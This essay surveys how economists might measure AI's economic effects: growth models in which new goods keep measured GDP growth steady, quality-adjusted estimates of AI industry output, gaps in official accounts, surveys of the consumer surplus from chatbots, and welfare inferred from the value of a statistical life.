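*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion while addressing a different problem. Standard growth models can explain two centuries of steady growth only if the quantity, quality or variety of goods rises exponentially, which requires past research to help new research by exactly the right amount. Horii instead assumes a constant number of new goods each year.

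Measured growth is then positive and steady if new goods keep arriving, each good gets cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages (after adjusting for quality), and very old goods take only a limited share of spending. The growth rate is the total gain to buyers from one good's price declines over its lifetime, divided by total spending on it.

In a simple example, every good in an economy sells one unit a year for 50 years, while its price falls in a straight line from 1 to zero relative to the newest goods. Over a good's lifetime, the price falls are worth 1 to its buyers and total spending is 25, so GDP grows 1/25, or 4%, a year. GDP doubles every 18 years even though the number of goods on sale and the quantity sold of each never change, because new goods at full price keep replacing old ones that have become almost worthless.

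The number of new goods per year cancels out of the formula for long-run growth. If AI doubled the number of new goods per year and each still went through the same 50-year life cycle, long-run growth would stay at 4%. If AI shortened that life cycle to 25 years, growth would be 8%. A boom in invention could therefore leave GDP growth unchanged, unless it also made products get cheaper and age faster.

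Horii judges GDP more favorably than Trammell does. In Horii's model, measured growth is closely related to money-metric utility, which measures a gain in well-being by the larger budget that would have made people just as well off. Measured growth tends to understate that gain, and the understatement can be enormous when there is a limit to how much well-being existing goods can provide. Horii gives the example of living 200 years ago, without modern medicine. For anyone who would refuse to do so on any budget, the gain since then is infinite by this measure.

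### Is the past a reasonable guide?

The physicist Jess Riedel, replying to Trammell's two-good example, argued that it was basically Baumol's cost disease and that neither automation nor new goods had much to do with it. Riedel rebuilt the model with both goods available from the start and productivity growing faster in good 1 than in good 2. At first nobody buys good 2. As spending later shifts toward it, GDP growth falls from the fast rate to the slow one, though neither productivity rate has changed. If the rates were 30% and 2%, automation could triple both and growth would still end up at 6%, below the initial 30%.

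On this view, the slowdown comes from a shift in human tastes. Such shifts have happened for as long as people have been getting richer, so there is no special reason for the next one to coincide with AI. Riedel thought that slow growth after AI surpassed human abilities would imply something odd about what people (or whoever controlled the economy) wanted. Demand will not run out as long as some of them want to do things on a limitless scale, such as exploring other galaxies.

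Trammell agreed that this is basically the Baumol effect, but thought the usual version of the argument too narrow. People who cite Baumol against explosive growth usually have in mind goods that only humans can make, such as handicrafts. The standard reply is that few such goods matter enough to prevent it. Trammell argued that the effect can arise even when machines make everything, if the technology that automates production also makes new goods possible.

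Trammell conceded part of the case for using the past as a guide. If AI only replaced workers, factories and researchers with faster versions, GDP growth would reliably rise a lot. But Trammell expects AI to change the direction of progress as well as its speed, so it would bring new products and faster production together. The new product that lowers GDP growth need not be one that people are about to buy. At 30% growth, the economy would soon be several orders of magnitude larger, and the product could appear at any point during that growth.

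Riedel asked which products people could never make, even in small amounts and with unlimited time to grow, without first automating everything. Riedel could think only of contrived ones, such as a human-made painting of a fully automated economy. If people would eventually have made the new goods anyway, AI only makes them arrive sooner. Trammell changed the piece's title to mention new goods and stressed that it was meant to show only that the effect was possible. Trammell would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost to GDP from automation, and that view matters more for forecasting than the models do.

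### Does smooth GDP hide revolutions?

*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), an earlier and more popular essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes the bolder claim that smooth GDP growth is almost no evidence that AI progress will be smooth. Wentworth argues that whatever AI makes cheap will lose weight in GDP, so GDP growth will mostly reflect goods that AI doesn't affect, such as paintings by the old masters.

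Wentworth imagines an economy that makes 3 units each of apples and brass, both priced at 1. A new technique cuts the price of brass to a tenth, and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Output triples from 6 to 18 at the old prices but rises only 36%, from 3.3 to 4.5, at the new prices, because each unit of brass now counts for a tenth as much.

US statisticians no longer value all of history at one year's prices, and the Fisher index they now use puts growth in this example at about 102%. Wentworth knew about the change and thought the conclusion survived it, but it survives only in part. Chain-weighting counts a boom at the prices people pay at the time, and doesn't erase it when the product later becomes cheap. If demand for brass had risen by more than its price fell, brass would have taken a growing share of spending and the boom would have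 dominated GDP.

A boom in something people already have plenty of still contributes little, even to a chained index. Trammell thought Wentworth's essay was making a very similar point. He disagreed, however, with its suggestion that GDP at old prices shows how strange the future would look to people today, because old prices would also make an ocean of free orange juice look like a boom, which it would not really be. Riedel made a similar complaint using the example of transistors, which cost about $1,000 each in 1949. At that price, today's output of chips would be worth vastly more than the whole world economy.

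### How fast Trammell expects GDP to grow

Trammell still thinks the argument for explosive growth is powerful. If robots can make everything, including more robots, then growth equals the fraction of output that goes into new robots times the number of robots each one could build in a year. If a robot could build one copy of itself a year and a fifth of output went into robots, the number of robots and GDP would both grow 20% a year. Better technology lets robots copy themselves faster, and the limit seems very high, since octopuses, which are fairly intelligent, can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

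A separate argument is that machines working at 100 times human speed could get through the next thousand years of ordinary economic history in ten. Trammell raises two objections. Some steps in developing technology may have to happen one after another, however many machines are available. The machines might also produce a different history, with more new goods and slower measured growth.

If people automate everything, Trammell's central guess is that growth will peak at one million to ten million times today's rate. Trammell gives a 50% chance that the peak falls between 10 and a trillion times today's rate, and a 25% chance that it falls below 10 times. Even then, slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation could hold growth back for two or three decades.

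Trammell also gives a one in three chance that GDP hits a permanent bottleneck before growth has risen tenfold. The cause could be a shortage of natural resources or of things people want but nobody can make more of, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts or human contact. A government could remove some of these bottlenecks by banning human labour and the renting of beaches. GDP growth would then take off again, but people would be worse off.

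Adding the two cases gives a probability of ⅓ + ¼ × ⅔, or one half, that growth never rises more than tenfold. Ten times today's world growth is about 30% a year, so Trammell's odds are even on whether growth ever gets much above Davidson's threshold. That half includes a one in six chance (¼ × ⅔) that people automate everything and growth still stays within the tenfold limit. Trammell calls these rough personal guesses, and they have no date attached.

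Trammell also names alternatives to GDP. Energy consumption would track how quickly civilization uses up the resources within its reach, and Trammell and Jones propose inferring living standards from what people pay to avoid death. According to Trammell, real GDP could still roughly measure how fast the world seems to be changing, provided that people's spending follows their attention.

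## Measuring the output of the AI industry

AI services are a new good that economists can measure from the production side. Most of the input is computing, which shows up in chip sales and electricity use. An estimate based on these data doesn't depend on what users would pay, and it should change early, because the AI industry has to produce the services before other industries can use them.

The fullest attempt to measure AI output is a Bank of Canada staff working paper, *Measuring the AI Economy* by Korinek and McKelvey (2026). It estimates that US AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in both 2024 and 2025, while spending on the computing behind that output grew by a little over 140% a year. Nearly all of the gap depends on how the paper adjusts for quality.

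### From electricity to dollars

For a given mix of chips, computing rises in proportion to electricity use, so Korinek and McKelvey started with projections of how much electricity AI data centers would use. They combined these with data on how much power each type of chip draws and how common it is to calculate how many hours each type ran. They then multiplied those hours by the hourly cost of renting that type, using the cheapest contract rate they could find and holding it constant over the three years.

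| Year | Compute spending | Growth | Computing done, in H100 equivalents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $36.9 billion | | 1.09 million | |
| 2024 | $90.5 billion | 145% | 3.41 million | 212% |
| 2025 | $219.2 billion | 142% | 10.7 million | 214% |

The H100, an Nvidia chip, serves here as a unit of computing. Computing grew faster than spending because newer chips do more per dollar.

The dollar figures are imputed rents. They treat a company that owns its chips as if it rented them, and they include the computing used to serve free users. This is an advantage over revenue figures, which exclude free chatbots.

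The electricity projections date from 2024, so the 2025 figures rest partly on a forecast. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimated spending from global chip sales. By that estimate, it grew 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference between the United States and the world, though one growth rate for 2024 is twice the other. By either method, spending more than doubled each year.

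### From dollars to capability

AI companies use computing mainly for inference and training. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Training is making new models, and here it includes research experiments. Companies rarely disclose the split, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed it was equal.

Measuring inference output requires a price index for AI of constant quality. One such index uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models. It groups the models into tiers by performance, uses the lowest price in each tier and chains the monthly changes with the Fisher formula. The price per token (a token is a fragment of a word) fell about 97% a year, or 35-fold. But newer models write longer answers, about 2.2 times as long each year on benchmark questions, so the price of an answer fell about 16-fold a year (35 ÷ 2.2).

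The estimate for training uses research on how fast algorithms improve. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year, so the same chips achieve nearly three times as much as they did a year earlier.

The calculation for 2025 then goes like this:

- Inference: spending rose 2.42-fold and the price fell about 16-fold, so output rose about 39-fold.
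- Training: computing rose 3.14-fold and each unit achieved about 2.8 times as much, so output rose about 9-fold.

Korinek and McKelvey report growth of 3,754% for inference and 788% for training. Their figure for all AI output, 2,271%, is the simple average of the two. The Fisher formula would give √(38.5 × 8.9), or 18.5-fold, a growth rate of about 1,750%. The result also depends on their assumption that computing is split equally between inference and training. If inference took a quarter of the computing, their method would give about 1,530%, and if it took three quarters, about 3,010%.

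### An island made of data centers

AI output is not the same thing as the AI industry's contribution to GDP. To estimate that, Korinek and McKelvey imagined that all AI activity took place on an island that buys electricity, chips and human labour from the mainland. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys in. They call this AI GDP. In 2025 it came to:

| Component | $ billion |
|---|---|
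| Training compute, counted as investment in models | +109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | +164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour to build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| Data center labour | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

Chips don't appear because the island's purchases of them cancel out its investment in them. Korinek and McKelvey estimated revenue by multiplying the cost of inference computing by 1.5, a markup based on what is known about AI companies' margins, rather than by adding up company accounts. They provisionally set the labour share of AI services at 10% of inference spending.

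AI GDP is $251 billion, about the revenue of US passenger airlines. In 2025 it grew 145% in current dollars. Adjusted for quality, it grew 2,658%, compared with 2,600% in 2024. Compute spending rose about sixfold over the two years, from $37 billion to $219 billion.

Real AI GDP grew faster than AI output for two main reasons. Services, whose price fell fastest, have a larger weight in AI GDP than in AI output. The electricity and labour that the AI industry buys also grew much more slowly than what it sells.

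The quantity rose 27.6-fold while the average price fell to about 9% of its level a year earlier, so spending rose 2.45-fold (27.6 × 0.089), which is the 145% increase. If buyers had bought only 11 times as much, spending would have stayed flat and the industry's share of the economy would have shrunk. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to what the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called immiserizing growth in 1958, in which a country exports more and more of something whose price is collapsing.

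Only the growth rates of AI GDP in constant dollars are meaningful, and they depend on the price index. The level was $31 trillion in 2025 in 2023 dollars, more than the output of the entire US economy, but it doesn't measure the industry's size because it values a huge increase in output at 2023 prices. Trammell's example of an ocean of orange juice valued at old prices has the same problem.

### One spending figure, many growth rates

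Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an independent estimate of the price fall. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

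Their 13-fold figure is close to Korinek and McKelvey's 16-fold, which is a better comparison than their 35-fold because a cost per question already allows for longer answers. The rate varied widely around the average. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a level of performance first became available, and 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a separate study, put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cited earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

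Applying different price falls to the same rise in inference spending in 2025, 142%, gives very different growth in output:

| Yearly fall in price | Where the figure comes from | Growth in inference output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spending left unadjusted | 142% |
| 25% | A fast fall by the standards of official price indexes | 220% |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, two years after a capability appears | 1,040% |
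| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 3,050% |
| 16-fold | Korinek and McKelvey | 3,750% |
| 35-fold | Korinek and McKelvey, ignoring longer answers | 8,380% |
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, newly available capability | 18,100% |

None of these rates is slow, and Korinek and McKelvey are right that growth would look extraordinary under any reasonable adjustment for quality. But a forecaster would have to choose a price index before using the growth rate itself or judging whether it had accelerated.

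Nils Lehr, commenting on the Epoch article, also pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy to users. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins on inference stayed roughly constant. They cite evidence that these margins are positive but modest, though they concede that they can see little of the companies' accounts. If margins shrank, their method overstates growth.

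A separate omission makes growth look too low, because the index adds a new top tier of models only in the month after its launch. As with new products in the CPI, this leaves out the gain from the launch itself. Even a growth figure of 2,600% therefore excludes the value of the first model that can do a job no machine could do before.

### Where AI sits in the official accounts

Official statistics report almost none of the AI industry's output separately. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, by Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that the US accounts have no product category that is only AI, although they track three kinds of circular saw blade for woodworking separately. The accounts group AI chips with other chips, AI software with other software, and the research that goes into models with other research.

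The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for national accounts, classifies AI as a distinct type of software, as Coyle and Poquiz explain, and recommends that countries record data as an asset, valued at what it cost to produce. Investment in AI should become easier to identify when countries adopt the new standard, but the classification does not include a price index, so improvements in quality could still go unrecorded. Adoption could also be slow. Korinek and McKelvey note that the change to count research and development as investment took decades to go from proposal to practice.

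Most AI use will not show up as investment. Slides from BEA (2024) give an example in which a telecommunications company pays a software firm $100 for an AI customer service application. The software firm buys $20 of other products to make it and adds $80 of value. GDP rises by $100, which is the $80 plus the $20 that its suppliers added. To avoid counting the $20 twice, GDP leaves out intermediate inputs, which are purchases that a business uses up in production.

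Now suppose the $20 pays for a subscription to an AI code generator, and a year later the same subscription produces 16 times as much code. If the software firm still sells one application for $100, GDP is still $100. A better price index would raise the measured output of the AI company, but it would raise the software firm's measured inputs by the same amount, so GDP would not change. Better AI raises GDP through this route only if the software firm sells more applications, or better or cheaper ones, and statisticians record the change.

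For the same reason, we can learn little about total US growth from the 2,600%. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that if all the quality gains in AI had passed directly into final goods and services, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They offer this as an upper bound and don't claim that errors in measuring AI are large enough today to change the headline figures much.

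Price indexes can also overstate inflation when products improve. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that software prices have risen recently, perhaps partly because companies are adding AI features. If a program costs 10% more because it now does much more, and statisticians don't adjust for that, the accounts record inflation where they should record growth.

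BEA has been working on the problem from several directions:

- **The size of the industry.** BEA could build a satellite account, a supplementary set of figures that regroups parts of GDP around a theme, as it already does for outdoor recreation. Highfill and colleagues describe the difficult step as splitting AI from everything else in each category, which would probably require private data or company filings. New government surveys would take many years. In June 2026 BEA's director, Arora (2026), nevertheless promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year.
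- **The industries that use AI.** New Space Economy's *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (2026) summarises two BEA working papers from 2026 that compare industries by how much they use AI. From 2022 on, total factor productivity in the heaviest users grew about 2 points a year faster than in other industries, and their prices rose about 2.3 points a year more slowly. The productivity result weakens when the researchers rank industries by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, so it may partly reflect which industries happened to do well after the pandemic.
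- **Free services.** BEA and Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia researchers have added an estimated value for free digital content, including AI, to experimental versions of the accounts. They treat it as a barter, according to BEA's summary of the work, in which users pay with their attention to advertising or marketing.

For now, analysts have to infer AI's contribution to GDP from investment. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI investment added about 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Imports offset part of the effect, because much of the equipment comes from abroad and GDP counts only domestic production.

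### An early signal that may be too early

Quality-adjusted AI output moves early. It was already growing more than 20-fold a year in 2024, when hardly any of AI's effect on other industries was visible. The data can also be current. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included an estimate that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. BEA's figures for US growth were 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, at annual rates. The third-quarter rate is fast, but economies have grown that fast in some quarters without AI.

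This indicator would have given a false signal in the past. The quality-adjusted output of semiconductors grew enormously for decades as each generation of chips did more for less money, and official price indexes understated that growth. Anyone who took growth in computing power as a sign of an imminent Industrial Revolution would have expected one since the 1970s, but the chip industry's share of GDP stayed modest and GDP growth stayed ordinary. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, AI capability is getting cheaper about six times as fast as computing did, but the faster decline does not by itself show that AI will affect GDP differently.

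Benchmark scores are a poor guide to what buyers gain. Suppose a model is worth $200 a month to a lawyer, who pays $20 a month for it. A year later that model costs $1.25 a month, and the lawyer switches to a better one that costs $20. The choice shows that the new model is worth at least $18.75 a month more to the lawyer than the old one, an increase of about 9%. Measured output has risen 16-fold, because spending has stayed at $20 while the price index has fallen 16-fold, but the lawyer's choice does not show that the new model is 16 times as useful.

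Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and value is uncertain, and that people use powerful models for trivial tasks. The cost of finished work probably falls much more slowly than the cost of a correct answer, because it also includes failed attempts, checking and the time of the person who approves the work.

Korinek and McKelvey argue that better chips and free internet services helped people do things, so their effect on the economy was limited by the size of the human activities they supported. Unlike chips, AI may replace human labour, which would remove that limit. The argument is plausible, but we can't test it by measuring AI output, because output would be rising 20-fold a year whether AI was replacing workers or only answering more of their questions.

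Nominal spending on AI as a share of the economy, read alongside the price of a given capability, is probably a more informative indicator than AI output. While AI competes mostly with older AI, its price keeps collapsing. Once it can do a large share of what people do, buyers will compare its price with wages, and the fall could slow or even reverse. Spending would then rise nearly as fast as output. If the spending share rises while prices are still collapsing, demand is growing even faster than prices are falling. A rising share while prices level off would look much more like a transition.

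Spending also needs no price index, and it cannot grow at its present rate for long without showing up in GDP. If AI GDP kept growing 145% a year from its 2025 level, it would reach about $3.7 trillion in 2028, roughly a tenth of the US economy. Its growth would then move headline GDP directly, whatever happened to the deflator. That leaves perhaps two or three years in which AI spending could give a warning that GDP did not. The main thing missing is a regularly published series. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates are a single set, and they depend on assumptions about margins and the split between training and inference. BEA's promised statistics would be much easier to rely on if the agency released them on a regular schedule.

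## Asking consumers what AI is worth to them

Most people who use AI chatbots pay nothing for them, so the industry's revenue is a poor measure of what the chatbots are worth to users. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Erwin Diewert and several co-authors have developed a way to estimate what a service is worth to its users by offering them money to stop using it. They call the resulting extension of GDP "GDP-B", where B stands for benefits.

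### Keep it or take the money

*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 2,885 US Facebook users in 2016 and 2017. The researchers offered each person one amount, chosen at random from twelve between $1 and $1,000, to give up Facebook for a month. They said they would carry out the choice of one participant in every 200, and would check online for 30 days that anyone who took the money stayed off Facebook. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, since by exaggerating how much Facebook was worth to them they could miss an offer they would have liked to take.

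The share of people who keep Facebook when offered each price to give it up traces out a demand curve, though one person's yes or no gives little information about how much they value it. According to the fitted curve, half of users would have kept it if offered $42.17 a month to give it up (95% confidence interval $32.53 to $54.47). Economists call the smallest sum someone would take to give something up their willingness to accept. It measures consumer surplus directly because people who give up a paid service also stop paying for it, so the sum already allows for the price.

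The same approach works for new features of products. The researchers asked 213 students in the Netherlands for the smallest sum they would accept to go without their phone cameras for a month. They then drew a random price and paid it to selected students who had asked for less, after covering their cameras with tape that would break if peeled off. The median was about €68 a month, for a part that cost $20 to $35 to make. The confidence interval ran from €34 to €137, so the estimate is very rough.

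### Adding the answers to GDP

The simpler of the two GDP-B formulas adds the value of free services to everyone's income:

total income = GDP in current dollars + willingness to accept × number of users

The extended growth rate is the growth of total income divided by the growth of the GDP deflator. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so total income that year was just GDP, $11.51 trillion. In 2017 GDP was $19.39 trillion, and Facebook's 202 million users, at $506 each a year, added $0.10 trillion. Including Facebook raises real growth over the 14 years from 28.82% to 29.50%, or about 0.05 percentage points a year.

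The other formula uses Hicks's reservation price to include the surplus from a good's arrival, and gives a difference of 0.11 points a year. This result depends heavily on the reservation price, which the researchers estimated at $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars. That estimate excluded answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers, and including them raised it to $8,126.

### Search engines and a false alarm

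Paying people to give up services is expensive, so the researchers also asked a much larger group what they would do if someone offered them money. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, collected 64,940 answers about giving up whole categories of digital services for a year. The median values were:

| Category | 2016 | 2017 |
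|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 |
| Messaging | $135 | $155 |

The sums may be so large because people who lost every search engine would have had no close substitute, and many needed search engines for their jobs.

These figures help test whether GDP-B would raise false alarms. If 200 million Americans had each valued search engines at the median, the increase between 2016 and 2017 would have been worth about $550 billion, or nearly 3% of GDP. Official growth in 2017 was 2.4%, so including search engines alone would have more than doubled it, even though they did not change radically that year. The confidence intervals for the two years overlap a great deal, so much of the increase may be noise. An indicator that can show that much growth by chance needs larger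 samples, or choices that have real consequences for respondents.

### What AI was worth in 2025 and 2026

The first widely quoted figure for AI was $97 billion a year. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes the calculation, which multiplied an average of $98 a month by 82 million US users and 12 months. That was about 0.33% of US GDP. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, later used the same $98 with a higher count of users and got $116 billion. They also repeated the survey:

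| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

Each person considered one offer, between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. Nobody received any money. The researchers surveyed only people who already used AI, and took the number of users from a separate survey of adoption.

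By July 2026 the consumer surplus from generative AI had reached $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?* But the value per user fell slightly after March, and all the growth since then came from new users.

The surplus is much larger than what users pay. Collis and Brynjolfsson, in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), compare the $97 billion with roughly $7 billion of US revenue from generative AI at four large companies in 2024. The 2026 paper compares its $172 billion with an estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent in 2025.

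Adding AI to GDP in this way would have raised growth by only about 0.2 percentage points in the year to July 2026. The surplus grew by $67 billion over that year, in an economy of around $30 trillion.

The typical user also didn't value AI very highly. In March 2026, half of users would have given it up for a month for about $11, or less than $140 a year. The median for messaging apps in 2017 was $155 a year, although that question was about a whole year and the two surveys are not strictly comparable. The mean for AI is more than ten times the median because a minority of users value it a great deal, and about 12% turned down even $500. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the median more than tripled while the mean rose 27%, so the survey's estimate of how fast AI's value is growing depends on which measure is used.

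The mean depends on the largest offer because the researchers cap every valuation at $500. Since 12% of users refused that amount, raising the cap to $1,000 could add up to $60 to the mean, an increase of nearly half. The cap also limits the total surplus the method can measure. If every American aged 18 to 64 used AI and refused every offer, the surplus would be 206 million × $500 × 12, or about $1.2 trillion a year. That is roughly 4% of GDP, so even a rise from zero to that maximum within a year would leave growth far below 30%.

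### How far to trust the answers

People can say anything when no money changes hands, but real payments don't produce very stable numbers either. Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018), in *How much is social media worth?*, ran auctions in which the lowest bidder was paid the second-lowest bid to close their Facebook account. Among 133 students bidding to stay off Facebook for a year, the mean bid was $2,076 and the median $200. These figures leave out 41 students who refused to bid and two who asked for more than $50,000. Counting all 43 as high bidders would raise the median to $600.

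Asking what people would pay for a service usually gives much lower figures than asking what they would accept to lose it, because people can't pay more than they have but can demand any amount. The gap can be especially large for free services, since people used to paying nothing may name a low price in protest. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors prefer to ask what people would accept, because users already have AI. In the 2019 study they also had people rank the loss of various services against cuts in salary, which gives results closer to what people would pay. The two methods agreed closely on the relative value of the services (a correlation of 0.91), so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

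The researchers argue that biases like these matter less when measuring changes over time, since they probably affect every survey in a similar way. That is reasonable over a year or two, but less convincing over a period when AI goes from a novelty to something people can't do their jobs without, or when free services start to charge.

A service can also be worth a lot to each user and still leave users worse off. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) offered US college students real money to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok on their own and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $24 and $6 to have all the participating students at their university leave, themselves included. Many used the apps mainly because they were afraid of missing out. In a repeat of the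 experiment with map apps, users still wanted money to give them up, even if everyone else did too.

Chatbots are less social than TikTok, but something similar could happen with them. Students may use AI because their classmates do, and job applicants because their rivals do. Almost half of the people in the March 2026 survey used it for work. Their answers reflect what they would lose if they alone stopped, which might be much more than they would lose if everybody stopped.

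Using AI at work creates another problem for GDP-B. If AI helps an employee produce more, GDP may already include some of the benefit in the employer's output. Adding the payment the employee would accept to give up AI could count that benefit twice.

The answers also depend on what substitutes people have. The average respondent used 2.6 AI products, and someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini, so adding up separate values for each product would understate what AI as a whole is worth. The researchers avoided this by asking about all AI tools together, but their figure still depends on the alternatives to AI. If search engines got worse, or people forgot how to write without help, the value of AI would rise even if AI had not improved. If people moved from search engines to chatbots, some of the growth in AI's surplus would be offset by a loss of surplus from search engines.

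Finally, people tend to ask for more money to give up AI as they get richer. Someone who would give it up for 1% of their income would ask for $40 a month when earning $4,000 and $80 when earning $8,000, even if AI hadn't changed. This seems to be a minor issue so far. In the 2026 survey, income was only weakly related to how much people valued AI, and the relationship was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how people used it. But if AI raised incomes quickly, it would become harder to tell whether AI was getting more useful or people were just getting richer.

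### What a perfect survey would fix

A perfect survey would capture the value of new and free goods that growth statistics miss, but Trammell argues that it would not solve the problem of non-homothetic tastes.

Trammell's two-good economy shows why. A perfect survey would measure how much good 2 is worth to people, and total income would soar during the 14 fast years. After that, the price of good 1 halves every year, but people also become slightly better off, and the amount of good 1 they would need to make up for losing good 2 doubles every year. The sum they would accept for giving up good 2 therefore stays the same, and total income, adjusted for prices, grows 1.5% a year, exactly as GDP does. The survey would measure how well off people are far better than GDP does, but growth in total income would still slow.

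A survey about chatbots would also miss most of AI's indirect benefits. Coyle and Poquiz point out that one of AI's main promises is to change how firms produce things. If AI helped a drug company find a cure for a disease, patients would benefit enormously but would not ask for more money to give up ChatGPT. Direct use could also become hard to ask about, because people offered money to give up AI may not think of the AI that companies are building into search results, phones and customer service.

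### How early and how often

Consumer surveys are cheaper and faster than national accounts. The median respondent to the March 2026 survey finished in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and the researchers published the results in April. They have run three surveys of AI users in about a year and could easily run one every month. However, the count of users may be less current, since the March 2026 estimate relied on adoption data from late 2025.

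Small changes would be hard to detect. The median value consumers placed on a month of Facebook fell 22%, from $48.49 in 2016 to $37.76 in 2017, and the researchers could not tell whether the drop was real. Collis said in an interview with BRINK, *How Do You Capture the Economic Value of Free Digital Services*, that the answers contain a lot of noise and that the method is less precise than GDP. A transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution should produce changes larger than 22%, at least if consumers use AI directly.

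The share of users who refuse $500 may be the easiest figure to follow, because calculating it does not require fitting a curve or capping the largest valuation. In March 2026, 12% refused, but only about 270 people considered each offer, so the true share could have been anywhere from 8% to 16%. Offering $500 to all 2,000 people in a survey would narrow that range to about 11% to 13%. If the share rose from 12% to 50% in a year or two, half of AI users would be unwilling to give it up for $6,000 a year, regardless of any change in GDP.

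## Inferring welfare from what people pay to avoid death

What people pay to avoid dying reflects far more of AI's benefits than surveys about chatbots, which miss most of the indirect ones. A worker who turns down a dangerous job is protecting everything they expect from the rest of their life, including their health, free services and products that nobody has invented yet. Trammell and Jones use such choices to measure how well off people are without GDP or a price index.

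### From danger money to well-being

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. In an example from Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000, so the VSL is $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million.

A high VSL doesn't by itself mean that life is good. A billionaire would pay more than a nurse to avoid the same risk, largely because money matters less to a billionaire. To allow for this, let *W* be the utility someone expects from the rest of their life, with death counted as zero, and let *m* be the marginal utility of spending, which is the utility that one more dollar would add. The dangerous job costs the worker a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing *W*, and the extra pay adds 1,000 × *m*. A worker who is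 only just willing to take the job must value the two equally:

1,000 × *m* = *W* ÷ 10,000

Rearranging gives *W* ÷ *m* = 10 million, which is the VSL. So

VSL = *W* ÷ *m*, and therefore *W* = VSL × *m*

Nobody can observe *m*, but people's saving reveals how fast it changes. Someone who spends a dollar today gains *m*. Someone who saves it at an interest rate *i* has 1 + *i* dollars next year, each worth whatever *m* is by then. People also care somewhat less about next year than about today, at a rate economists call time preference and write as *ρ*. Anyone content with how much they save must therefore have

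*m* today = *m* next year × (1 + *i*) ÷ (1 + *ρ*)

Economists call this the Euler equation. With interest at 5% and time preference at 1%, *m* next year is 1.01 ÷ 1.05, or 96%, of *m* today. More generally, *m* grows at about *ρ* − *i* a year, which is usually a negative number. Since *W* is the VSL times *m*, their growth rates add up:

growth of *W* = growth of the VSL + *ρ* − *i*

### Why no price index is needed

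If inflation rises by 10 percentage points and nothing else changes, people's pay grows 10 points faster. The amount they would pay for safety, and therefore the VSL, also grows 10 points faster. Lenders want 10 points more interest to make up for the falling value of money, so the two changes cancel.

Trammell and Jones show this with American data from the 1940s. In current dollars, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew 10.6% a year and the interest rate was 1.5%. In 2024 prices, the VSL grew 5.2% a year and the interest rate was −3.9%. With a 1% rate of time preference, lifetime utility grew 10.1% a year either way. Even a large error in the price index would cancel in the same way, so the estimate doesn't depend on the reservation price of a smartphone, which nobody knows.

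The formula also doesn't require tastes to be homothetic or to stay the same. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL*, an earlier version of the argument, requires utility in any year only to change smoothly with small changes in spending.

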